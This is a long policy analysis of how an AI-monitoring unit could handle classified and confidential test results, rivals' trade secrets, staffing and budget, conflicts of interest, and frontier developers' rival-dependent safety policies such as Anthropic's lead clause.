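Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets three levels of classified information based on how much its disclosure could harm national security: Confidential (damage), Secret (serious damage) and Top Secret (exceptionally grave damage). A clearance means the government has investigated someone and trusts her with information up to one of these levels. She also needs a work-related reason to see a particular file. An analyst with a Top Secret clearance who studies Chinese chips can't open a file on pathogen tests out of curiosity.

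The government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. A company's model therefore doesn't become classified just because it is dangerous, though the unit's test of it might be classified. But under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone writes it down. If a model produced such information, the company's own engineers might have no right to read it. No higher court has settled how far that rule binds private citizens.

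The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal official to disclose company secrets she learned on the job unless a law authorises her to. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, usually doesn't authorise disclosure, because it exempts confidential commercial information that came from outside the government. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information counts as confidential at least when a company customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The company doesn't have to prove that publication would cause it substantial competitive harm.

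Suppose a journalist asks for the unit's file on developer A's unreleased model. The unit would withhold the training details. The model's score on the unit's own tests is a harder case. The unit produced the score, but it might reveal something A supplied in confidence, and A could sue to stop its release. It is better to agree beforehand, in each access agreement, what the unit may publish and when.

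CAISI's agreements seem to favour keeping results confidential. A presentation by NIST (2026) lists "confidential sharing of evaluation results" among their terms, and permission for CAISI's staff to try to break a model's safeguards. This may help explain why CAISI's best-known public evaluations are of Chinese open-weight models, which it can test without promising the developer anything.

In Europe, Article 78 of the AI Act protects trade secrets, source code, investigations and classified information. It binds the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps to apply the Act. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, and they must secure it and delete it when they no longer need it. A monitoring unit under this rule would want to keep last year's results to compare with this year's, and it would have to show why it still needed them.

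Article 78 sets no penalty of its own for an official who leaks, but EU staff owe a duty of professional secrecy under the treaties and can be disciplined for breaching it. The EU's public-access rules are more flexible than the American ones, because they allow the Commission to release commercial secrets when an overriding public interest requires it. An American official who wanted to warn the public about an unreleased model would need the company's consent or another law authorizing the disclosure.

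### Who tests what in Washington

CAISI deals with the companies, but it lacks much of the secret knowledge that the tests require. In November 2024 its predecessor set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce to bring in that knowledge. The founding members included the Defense Department and the NSA, the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. CAISI chairs the group and provides the model to be tested. Scientists at a nuclear laboratory can tell whether the model's answer reveals something important, which a software engineer at CAISI usually can't.

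The TRAINS taskforce had participants from more than 10 agencies in May 2026, and NIST said that month that CAISI's agreements with developers also support testing in classified environments. But TRAINS grew out of a memorandum by President Biden, which Trump replaced in June with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). The new memorandum is addressed to fifteen senior officials, and the Commerce Secretary, who oversees CAISI, isn't one of them. Under it, the NSA's director and the Director of National Intelligence are to prepare standard methods for testing AI in national security. NIST doesn't appear to have announced the end of TRAINS, so the taskforce probably still exists, with a weaker claim to lead this testing.

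The NSA has gained the most. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House executive order from the same month, calls for a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", and NIST is only consulted. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cites a report that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department had been at odds over this work. DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reported that by August the NSA's deputy director wanted access to all models.

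The NSA also has an AI Security Center, which ExecutiveGov now calls the Super Intelligence Security Center. Under the June memorandum, the center helps willing companies protect their models, for example by sharing intelligence on thieves and helping vet staff. The Energy Department controls nuclear weapons information and runs the laboratories with expertise in it. In August its Office of Science signed an agreement with NIST to collaborate on AI. The intelligence agencies also set their own rules. Under a law summarised in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*, their chief AI officer writes testing standards for public models that run on classified systems.

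This division suits hacking, where the NSA has the expertise, better than it suits comparing developers. Nobody is clearly responsible for comparing CAISI's results, the NSA's results and the intelligence reports.

A shortage of secure computers also limits what cleared testers can do. The America First Policy Institute reports that the US military's Central Command acquired 28 advanced Nvidia chips for classified work in 2025. Central Command's chief data officer said that, as far as he knew, nobody else in the Defense Department had as much computing power on classified networks. At the time, commercial data centres were installing such chips by the tens of thousands. Twenty-eight chips might be enough to run a large model, but probably not to make the thousands of long attempts that a thorough hacking test requires.

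An agency can avoid some of this by turning secret knowledge into an unclassified tool. Anthropic says that in 2025 the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency gave it a list of nuclear warning signs that engineers without clearances could read. Anthropic used the list to build a filter that separates dangerous questions from ordinary ones about nuclear power or medicine.

### One finding in three versions

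Suppose the unit finds in March that developer A's unreleased model can help someone make a biological weapon. It writes first for cleared officials:

> Developer A's model, due for release in June, helped 13 of 20 testers pass a written exercise on one stage of producing agent X. Four of 20 passed with only a search engine. An intelligence source reports that group Y has the materials but has been failing at this stage since last year. Confidence is moderate because nobody did the laboratory work. Counter-terrorism officials should watch group Y's purchases now.

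Even in this version, the intelligence agency has hidden its source's identity, so readers have to trust the agency's opinion of how reliable the source is.

The company gets a second version:

> Without its safeguards, your model helped 13 of 20 testers pass a written exercise on producing a biological weapon, compared with 4 of 20 who passed using only a search engine. It mostly helped testers work out why a procedure had failed. The unit has attached 30 similar exercises that are unclassified. Please reply by 15 April with the changes you plan, and the unit will repeat the original test.

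The company isn't told the agent, the stage or the group, so its engineers don't know exactly which knowledge to block. They may block a lot of harmless biology and miss the dangerous part. They also can't check whether the original exercise was sound. The government could clear a few of the company's employees to read more, but the America First Policy Institute says that developers' staff are mostly foreign nationals, who normally can't get an American clearance. The attached exercises partly make up for the missing details.

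The public version is shorter still:

> In March the unit tested an unreleased model that gave people substantial help with one part of making a biological weapon. The developer is changing its safeguards. The unit will name the model and publish the result of a second test on the day of release, or by 30 September at the latest.

Withholding the company's name for now protects A's launch plans. But the public version also omits the numbers, so readers can't tell whether "substantial" means 13 testers out of 20 or only 7. The unit should put the numbers back, because they don't help a terrorist or a rival. The anonymity is weak anyway. With about five frontier developers, each rival knows that it isn't the one, which leaves four candidates, and rumours about release dates may reduce them to one.

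Leaving doubts out of the public version of a classified report can be worse than leaving out details. In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies published a short paper on Iraq's weapons, based on a classified estimate. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that the public paper had dropped many of the phrases that marked uncertainty, such as "we judge", and had not named the agencies that disagreed. Readers without clearances therefore thought the agencies were more certain than they were.

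To prevent this, the unit should state its verdict and its confidence in the same words in all three versions. In the example, the unit should also tell the public that nobody did the laboratory work. An inspector cleared to see all three versions should compare them before publication and report any difference in meaning to the legislature. The company could check the public version for trade secrets but could not alter the verdict.

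### Keeping rivals' secrets apart

A developer will share little with a unit that might, even by accident, pass its methods to a competitor. An analyst who has just seen how A fixed a weakness might mention the solution while helping B with the same problem. Suppose the unit has 12 analysts and watches five developers. If everyone can read everything, the number of ways for one person to expose one company's secrets is

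12 × 5 = 60

If two analysts test each developer's models and see only that developer's details, the number falls to

2 × 5 = 10

The other two analysts compare the companies. They see each company's scores and approximate computing power, and a plain description of each weakness, but not the model weights or training methods.

Barriers have a downside, as the story of the Soviet bomber engines showed. If A's testers and B's testers see the same strange failure but can't discuss it, nobody will notice that both models have it. The plain descriptions reduce this risk. The director should also be able to open a barrier for a stated reason, with a record of who read what.

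The White House has planned similar precautions for its voluntary testing scheme, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). During the 30-day review, only some employees could access a model, which would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs. But officials from several agencies would take part, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers.

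Logs and locked rooms offer little protection against someone who is authorized to be there. In autumn 2026 the FBI charged an OpenAI employee with hiding a recording device in a conference room where executives held confidential discussions, including about the company's dealings with government. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reports that the device was plugged in behind a television. No court has yet tested the allegation. A unit that holds five companies' secrets would be a more attractive target than any one of them.

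Staff will also leave for better-paid jobs at the companies they have been testing. The Trade Secrets Act, as worded, covers serving officials, so the unit should have its analysts sign a confidentiality agreement that continues after they leave. Federal conflict-of-interest law already requires an official to step back from matters that affect a company with which she is negotiating a job. If developer C is recruiting an analyst, the unit should also end her access to the secrets of C's rivals on the same day, because C would gain those secrets by hiring her. It could then give her unrelated work for six months before she goes. If followers trail the leader by four to eight months, much of what she remembers will be out of date by then.

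The unit also needs a rule on share dealing. An analyst who knows that a model has failed a safety test may be able to predict a delayed launch and a fall in the developer's share price. American law forbids officials to trade on such information, but it is simpler to ban the unit's staff from owning shares in AI developers and their main suppliers.

Competition law matters because the unit talks to every rival. American antitrust law can punish competitors who reach an understanding through a go-between, even if they never meet. If the unit told developer B that developer A's launch had slipped to September, B might feel safe raising its prices.

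Until 2023 the American competition authorities had a rough safe harbour for surveys of competitors, written for health care but relied on by other industries. A third party had to collect the data, which had to be at least three months old and come from at least five firms, with none supplying more than a quarter of the total. The authorities withdrew the rule partly because it had become too permissive. Frontier AI would barely have met it, since readers could infer a lot about each company from an average of five well-known ones. The unit can still tell a developer about a flaw in its own model without saying who else has it. It should never pass on launch dates, prices or hiring plans.

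### How much should it classify?

The best argument for classification is that it protects the tests. Publishing a weapons exercise could spoil the test and also help a terrorist. Revealing intelligence sources or unpatched software flaws could do similar harm, so even strong supporters of openness should accept secrecy in all three cases.

Officials also argue that secrecy encourages candour. Jay Clayton of the Super Intelligence Force wants talks between companies and government to be "candid and comprehensive", according to MeriTalk. Companies need confidentiality to speak candidly, but an agreement backed by the Trade Secrets Act can provide it without classification. Classification adds longer prison terms, but shuts out every scientist without a clearance, including those best able to find a mistake in the test.

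Official reviews have repeatedly found that agencies classify too much. In 1970 a Pentagon task force led by the physicist Frederick Seitz concluded that the department could usefully reduce its classified scientific and technical information by perhaps 90%. It doubted that such information would stay secret for five years and thought others might learn it within one. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission attributed overclassification to officials' incentives, since they risk punishment for disclosing too much but not for classifying too much.

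In 2006, the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises classification, audited 1,353 records that agencies had removed from the open shelves of the National Archives. It found that 24% clearly shouldn't have been classified and another 12% were doubtful, even though the people who made these decisions were professionals applying written rules. The error rate for new secrets may well be lower, since these records had already been public.

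Secrecy also makes errors in AI testing harder to challenge. Under the June order, the NSA shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate". Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute objects that a company can decline to hand over its model but can't see or contest the test used to label it (Breaking Defense, 2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check.

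The public is in no better position. The White House decided not to publish even the framework for its voluntary testing scheme. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations as saying that the country can't have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Members of Congress can be in the same position. When CAISI stopped publishing its findings, Senator Budd's office (2026) had to rely on reports that someone had ordered the halt when it asked about it.

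Classifying a finding doesn't even reliably keep it secret. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner told a public hearing that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and attributed this to the head of the NSA. An unnamed official then gave a milder account in Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), saying that the model had found weaknesses within hours but that this didn't mean it could have exploited them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. A bank deciding how urgently to improve its defences had two very different accounts and no official text to help it choose between them. A three-sentence public version that named no systems would have served everyone better.

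On this evidence, the unit should classify only weapons exercises, intelligence sources and unfixed flaws. It should publish its general methods, its level of confidence and, after each model's release, the model's name and test result. Publishing results also makes political editing easier to spot, because outsiders can compare them with a minister's claims.

The Federation of American Scientists sensibly proposes that research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure buildings and cleared staff, review the secret part of the government's tests. Developers don't fund these centres, but the Pentagon does, so the centres might hesitate to embarrass it. The review would also take time out of a 30-day window. A unit could avoid that delay by having the centres check each test before the first model arrives. It should also set a one-year review date for every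 technical secret and release those it can no longer justify keeping secret.

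## What staff and budget does it need?

A unit that tests models, compares companies and keeps each company's secrets from the others needs a mix of skills seldom found in one office. The budget in the Institute for Progress's cost model for CAISI would fund about 39 people to monitor AI and run tests. The table shows one way to divide them.

| Specialists | People | What goes wrong without them |
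|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineers | 14 | Poor scaffolding makes a strong model look weak, so the ranking is wrong |
| Cyber specialists | 6 | Nobody can tell a solved puzzle from an attack that would work on a real bank |
| Biologists and chemists | 4 | The unit raises the alarm over textbook facts, or misses the one step that a terrorist couldn't manage |
| Intelligence analysts | 4 | News of a stolen model never reaches the person ranking the developers |
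| Statisticians | 3 | The unit reports a chance difference as a lead, and can't say how many of its alerts are false |
| Economists | 3 | The unit measures today's models and misses the chips and money behind next year's |
| Briefing writers | 3 | The minister gets forty pages and acts on none of them |
| Lawyers | 2 | The unit signs an access agreement that stops it from warning anyone |

Engineers are the largest group because they do more than run benchmarks. IFP says testers also read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was faulty. With fourteen engineers, the unit could assign two to each of five developers and have four left to build tools.

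### What 84 million dollars would pay for

IFP concluded that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do all the tasks that the White House and the Commerce Secretary had given it, or $26 million a year for a limited version. It estimated how many people each task would need, consulted staff at leading evaluation organisations, and compared its numbers with UK AISI's.

The model starts from a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. It multiplies this by 1.8 to cover the other costs of employing someone at NIST, which gives about $350,000 a person. Four streams of work come to $52 million, and the other $32 million is for support staff, overhead, contracts and computing. IFP's published rates explain most of that:

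| Item | Basis | $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | about 10 people | 3.5 |
| Developing tests and standards | about 70 people | 24.6 |
| Monitoring AI and running the tests | about 39 people | 13.7 |
| Sharing findings, shaping foreign standards, working with industry | about 29 people | 10.2 |
| Leaders, briefers and other support staff | one for every six people above | 8.7 |
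| Other overhead | 10% of all staff costs | 6.1 |
| Contracts and grants | 10% of everything above | 6.7 |
| Computing | 8% of the same base | 5.3 |
| Total | | about 79 |

IFP's range for support staff is one for every six to ten specialists, and one for every ten brings the total down to about $74 million. To reach $84 million at these rates, CAISI would need one for every four. IFP describes its total as "up to" $84 million, and either figure is several times CAISI's budget.

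A more doubtful assumption is that tests can run for many years without major changes, so engineers can build them first and then move to other work. By May 2026 the best models were already too capable for UK AISI's main hacking tests, and CAISI changed its own suite between May and July. A unit should therefore expect to pay for new tests every year.

A founder who wants only the monitoring team can apply the same rates to its $13.7 million:

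13.7 × 7/6 × 1.1 × 1.18 ≈ 20.7

About $21 million a year would therefore cover 39 specialists, six or seven support staff, some contractors and computing. This estimate assumes someone else builds most of the tests.

### Does CAISI have 10 million or 15 million?

Both figures for CAISI's 2026 budget are right, but only one includes a loan. Congress provided $10 million for the year. The Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects at federal agencies, had also lent CAISI $10 million to cover 2025 and 2026, or about $5 million a year:

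10 + (10 ÷ 2) = 15

The Associated Press gives the $10 million, and IFP adds half the loan.

Congress's 2026 funding agreement gave NIST $55 million for AI research, including "up to" $10 million for CAISI, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*. The loan from the Technology Modernization Fund (TMF) covered only the years to September 2026, and CAISI may have to repay some of it. MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* reports that in February 2024 the fund began requiring agencies to repay at least half of any new investment, and that it has prioritized full repayment since May 2025.

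### What Congress did with the request for 27 million

The White House asked for $27 million for the fiscal year that began on 1 October 2026. Of this, $11 million would continue existing work and $16 million would pay for faster testing of frontier systems, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress in America and abroad. IFP notes that officials prepared the request before Mythos and GPT-5.5 came out.

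Congress has not yet provided the money. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) sent its Commerce Department spending bill to the full House in May, and the committee's Democrats complain that it cuts research at NIST. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own text on 12 November, with a summary that lists $1.1 billion for NIST and doesn't mention CAISI.

Congress had passed none of its regular spending bills when the fiscal year began, as The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026) reports. A stopgap law funds the government until 11 December, and the White House has already sent Congress requests for the next one. Stopgaps usually hold agencies near the previous year's level, so CAISI probably has about $10 million now, without the loan.

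A separate bill would write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The House Science Committee backed it unanimously in June, according to Roll Call (2026). Appropriators would still have to provide the money, and the authorised amount is smaller than the White House's request.

Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, thinks CAISI will need closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that he did so because, in his view, nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI needs. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cites a House rule that keeps such bills below a ceiling set by the appropriators, currently $20 million.

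At IFP's rates, each employee costs about $454,000 a year once contracts, computing and overhead are included. The competing sums would then pay for roughly these numbers of people:

| $ million a year | Where the figure comes from | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Congress, for 2026 | 22 |
| 15 | The same, with half the loan | 33 |
| 20 | House Science Committee's bill | 44 |
| 26 | IFP's limited version | 57 |
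| 27 | White House request for 2027 | 59 |
| 84 | IFP's full version | 185 |
| 100 | Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | 220 |

The $20 million in the House bill would almost cover the monitoring team, but CAISI also has to write standards, build tests and deal with industry.

IFP suggests some ways to raise money without a larger appropriation. NIST's leaders could move funds from other laboratories, although the 2026 spending deal bars agencies from cutting more than 5% of a programme's staff or money without Congress's approval. The Commerce Department has a fund for one-off expenses, which would be better suited to buying computers than paying salaries. Congress could also create a foundation through which companies and charities would support NIST's work. A unit that ranks AI companies should refuse money from them, even for fellowships, because low-ranked companies would have good reason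 to suspect that donations had influenced the ranking.

### London has more money, and Brussels has more lawyers

UK AISI shows what a budget close to that of IFP's full version can support. According to the Associated Press, CAISI's $10 million is about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, while Transformer reports that UK AISI's budget is almost six times CAISI's $15 million. Both comparisons imply that UK AISI has $80–90 million a year. Transformer also reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, and UK AISI has advertised a technical team of over 100.

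IFP calculates that America would spend $850 million a year if it gave AI evaluation the same share of government spending as Britain does. That looks too high, because federal spending is roughly four times British government spending, so the same share would be about $350 million. Neither number is a good target, because the cost of testing depends on how many models there are, and a larger country doesn't have to test more of them.

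UK AISI's extra money seems to produce results. OpenAI's published safety documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI, according to Transformer. (CAISI may have found some that the companies agreed to keep confidential.) UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, so technical findings can reach him quickly. CAISI apparently tested Anthropic's models days before the government restricted their export in June, but its results seem to have had little influence on the decision, and more staff wouldn't have changed that.

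In May 2024, the European Commission planned for the EU AI Office to have more than 140 staff, including technology specialists, lawyers, policy specialists and economists. Only some of them would supervise general-purpose models, because the office also promotes European AI research and helps businesses adopt AI. It also needs more lawyers than a monitoring unit would, because companies can challenge fines in court.

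### Paying people who could earn more elsewhere

AI companies advertise salaries above $300,000 for experienced researchers, and the shares they grant can be worth more than the salary. IFP wants CAISI to hire its most senior people on a special federal pay scale for scientists. In 2025 the maximum on that scale was $225,700, only about $30,000 above the ordinary federal maximum. UK AISI has advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000, which is high for the British civil service but far below what the companies pay.

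OpenAI has proposed giving CAISI hiring powers like those the government used to staff its semiconductor programme. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) objects that such powers speed up hiring but don't close the pay gap. Congress could close some of that gap. Paying each of the fourteen engineers an extra $150,000 would cost $2.1 million a year, about a tenth of the monitoring team's $21 million.

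Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that CAISI should recruit talented people for "tours of duty". Some good researchers will accept lower pay for a couple of years, but a unit of 40 people on two-year tours has to replace 20 of them every year. If a security clearance takes six months, each newcomer spends a quarter of the tour unable to read classified files.

The unit can borrow specialists it doesn't need permanently. Other agencies can lend staff and keep paying them, which suits biologists from the national laboratories. Another federal scheme lets universities and non-profits lend people, but excludes commercial companies. IFP considers these arrangements too piecemeal to support even a limited CAISI. Experts on loan from an agency may also hesitate to contradict it, because it will decide their next promotion.

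Outside contractors are useful for laboratory work and for building tests, but the unit's own employees should compare the companies and keep the files behind the comparison. Many firms that build AI tests also sell services to AI developers. The Office of Net Assessment spent most of its money on contractors and kept about a dozen staff, but it didn't hold trade secrets that its contractors' other clients wanted.

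Khan argues that computing costs less than scarce experts, because testing a model takes far less computing power than training one. This is true for short tests. Suppose a unit runs 500 tasks ten times each, at an invented price of $10 an attempt. Testing one model would cost $50,000, and testing 60 would cost $3 million, which fits within IFP's $5.3 million. But if next year's tasks are ten times as long, testing 60 models would cost $30 million. The unit could save money by giving the long tests only to the few models that do well on the short ones. Secure computers for classified tests would cost extra.

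### Can former lab employees judge their old companies?

A staff member who used to work at a developer may go easy on it because she has friends there, owns its shares or hopes to return. Research on patents suggests that the hope of a job can influence decisions. In a 2018 study, the economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them.

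But in 2015 Ed deHaan and colleagues published a study of lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator. They found that lawyers who later left for private law firms had, on the whole, been tougher in enforcement, perhaps because winning hard cases showed off their skill. Similarly, finding a serious flaw in a famous model is good for an AI tester's reputation, but keeping quiet about one might please a future employer.

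Khan replies that a credible evaluator has to hire people from frontier companies, because few people elsewhere have the expertise. That argument is strong for some posts, mainly those that involve getting the best performance out of a new model, but weak for statisticians, biologists, economists and lawyers, who can learn what they need about AI on the job. Perhaps half of the fourteen engineers need to have worked at a frontier developer. They should come from several developers, and someone who has never worked for the developer being evaluated should check each result. The unit could also remove the developer's name from a model's answers before staff grade them.

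Suspicion of former employees of AI developers can go too far. Transformer attributes the White House's removal of Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher chosen to lead CAISI, partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. A director could cite clear conflict-of-interest rules when politicians question her staff's loyalty.

US law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, with an exception for small shareholdings. Ethics rules also normally keep them off matters involving a former employer for a year. A tester can avoid these conflicts by working on another company's models, but someone who ranks developers can't, because ranking one company lower helps its competitors. This is a second reason, besides insider trading, to ban the unit's staff from owning shares in developers.

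A ban on owning shares is awkward for recruits from privately held companies, who may have to wait months for a chance to sell. The government can let officials defer tax on shares they sell to avoid a conflict of interest. Until they sell, recruits could build tests that the unit uses on every model, provided they have no part in grading or ranking.

The law does little to stop staff from leaving to work for the companies they monitored. A former official can never represent a company before the government on a specific matter that she handled personally, but she can usually take a job there the next day and work on its models. A long ban on such jobs would put off many recruits. It is more reasonable to require six months of unrelated work before leaving, which the unit needs anyway to protect companies' secrets. This would take up a quarter of a two-year tour but only an eighth of a four-year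 term, so the unit should offer longer terms to anyone who will see several companies' secrets.

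## Can a developer run such a unit inside the company?

A developer already employs many of the specialists a monitoring unit would need, and it can test its own unreleased models without asking anyone's permission. It may also need to compare itself with rivals, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both written safety policies whose requirements depend partly on what other developers do.

### Policies that depend on rivals

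Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to bring its models' risks down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. That month it rewrote the policy. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), requires it to delay a model in two situations:

- Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will imminently, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". It must then make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It must delay development and deployment as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
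- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It must then match their safety as far as it can judge, and delay until it does.

A close race against one careless rival fits neither description. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing, but the policy wouldn't require it to. Anthropic probably has a duty to delay if the careless rival is a year behind, but probably not if the rival is only a month behind.

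Anthropic's reason for the change is that if it stopped alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes a second reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a danger threshold could trigger very burdensome measures, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. The new policy reduces that incentive, but it gives Anthropic more reason not to admit to a clear lead.

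The lead clause may already matter. A "highly capable" model is one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. One way to cross it is for AI progress to double in pace, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met this threshold, based on the models it expects to build. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had not met it. If the expected models are imminent, how the clause applies now depends on how close the nearest competitor is and whether Anthropic can show that it has contained the risk.

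In the April 2025 update to its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It says it would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed. It would also announce the adjustment, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

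To use this clause, OpenAI has to estimate what the rival's model can do and how well its safeguards work. That is easier than estimating a lead, because OpenAI can test the rival's released model. OpenAI can't test the rival's internal security the same way.

### A three-month lead, give or take two

Suppose a company with a policy like Anthropic's believes it leads its nearest rival by three months, give or take two months. It has a highly capable model, and its engineers need two more months to finish the safeguards. Anthropic's policy doesn't quantify "significant lead" or "clear evidence", so the company has to choose both thresholds.

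If the errors follow a bell curve and there is a 95% chance that the true lead is between one month and five, the choices work out like this:

| A "significant" lead is at least | Chance that the lead is that long | Pause if the company must be 80% sure? | Pause if it must be 95% sure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 98% | Yes | Yes |
| 2 months | 84% | Yes | No |
| 3 months | 50% | No | No |
| 4 months | 16% | No | No |

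The same evidence supports either decision, so a company that picks its definitions after seeing the estimate can get the answer it wants.

The estimate also determines how long a pause lasts. If the company stops work and the rival carries on at the same pace, the lead shrinks by a month every month:

length of pause = lead − smallest significant lead

If the smallest significant lead is two months, an estimated lead of three months gives a one-month pause, so the duty to delay ends halfway through the work on the safeguards. The company is obliged to finish them only if its actual lead is four months or more, which has a 16% chance.

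| True lead | Length of pause | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | None | Sales staff, and shareholders who want an early launch |
| 3 months | 1 month | Safety staff, who get half the time they need |
| 5 months | 3 months | Safety staff, people the model might harm, and the rival, which catches up |

Executives may favour a low estimate for safety reasons as well as financial ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a leading company can do more to improve the industry's safety practices, but admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. An executive who believes this may sincerely think that giving up the lead would make the world less safe.

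When the company raises money, it has the opposite incentive, to report a large lead, because investors pay more for a developer that is well ahead. A monitoring unit should therefore use the same estimate of the lead for investors and for safety decisions. American securities law punishes companies that mislead investors about important facts, so a company would take a legal risk if it told shareholders that its lead was five months and told its safety committee that it was one month.

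The estimate can also overstate the company's lead, because the company knows its own unreleased models but mostly sees only what its rivals have released. If a rival finishes its models two months before releasing them, an apparent lead of three months is really one month. Anyone who opposes a pause can always argue that a rival may be hiding a better model, since no company can prove otherwise. On a strict reading of "clear evidence", the duty to delay might never apply. The unit could address this by deciding in advance how much to subtract from the apparent lead, such as each rival's average delay between finishing a model and releasing it.

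Anthropic has since delayed a model without saying that the clause required it. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, it moved pretraining, the long first stage of building its next model, from November to January. Amodei said no safety incident caused the delay, and that it had helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. In October, Mowshowitz (2026) had concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company would not slow down on its own, based on its share-offering documents. The delay is at least a partial counterexample, though a delay of about six weeks would use up about half of a three-month lead if rivals kept going.

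Competition still seems to limit how far Anthropic will go. Amodei recommends that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, but Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait.

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Until the pause ends, rivals and public trackers will be using its older models for comparison, so they will underestimate its lead.

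### To whom should the unit report?

| The unit reports to | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The chief executive | Can stop a training run the same day | Has to explain the delay to investors |
| A safety committee of senior staff | Understands the evidence | Its members work for the chief executive and usually own shares |
| The board | Can overrule the chief executive | Meets seldom, and sees what managers show it |
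| Internal audit | Independent of managers | Usually checks decisions afterwards, and may lack technical skill |

Jonas Schuett's *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023) adapts a common way of arranging these roles. The first line is the teams that build and sell models, who must manage the risks they create. The second line is risk specialists, who advise and challenge those teams. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of both and reports to the board. Schuett acknowledges that there is little good evidence on how well this arrangement works.

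A monitoring unit belongs in the second line. It would estimate the lead, and the auditors would check that it had followed its own method and that nobody had pressed it to change the result. If the auditors made the estimate themselves, nobody else in the company would be independent enough to check it.

Banks have used the three lines for years, and JPMorgan's experience shows how they can fail. In January 2012, one of its investment offices was exceeding a limit on risk. The bank kept the limit but adopted a new formula for measuring risk, which a member of that office had developed, and the office's measured risk fell by about half. The office kept trading and lost about $6 billion. An AI company could make the same mistake by letting its product team choose the tests used to decide whether the company has a significant lead.

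In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024), Schuett argues that internal auditors could find safety practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture and receive whistleblowers' reports. He also warns that audits slow work down, that senior managers can capture the audit function, and that its success depends on the auditors' ability to recognise a bad practice. Anthropic's policy commits the company to regular internal reviews but doesn't mention an audit department. Anthropic's shares trade on Nasdaq, which, unlike the New York Stock Exchange, doesn't require listed companies to have an internal audit department.

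Anthropic discloses a good deal about who writes and approves its reports on the risks of its models. Its own experts draft one every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the company's scaling policy, approve the report and then show it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees.

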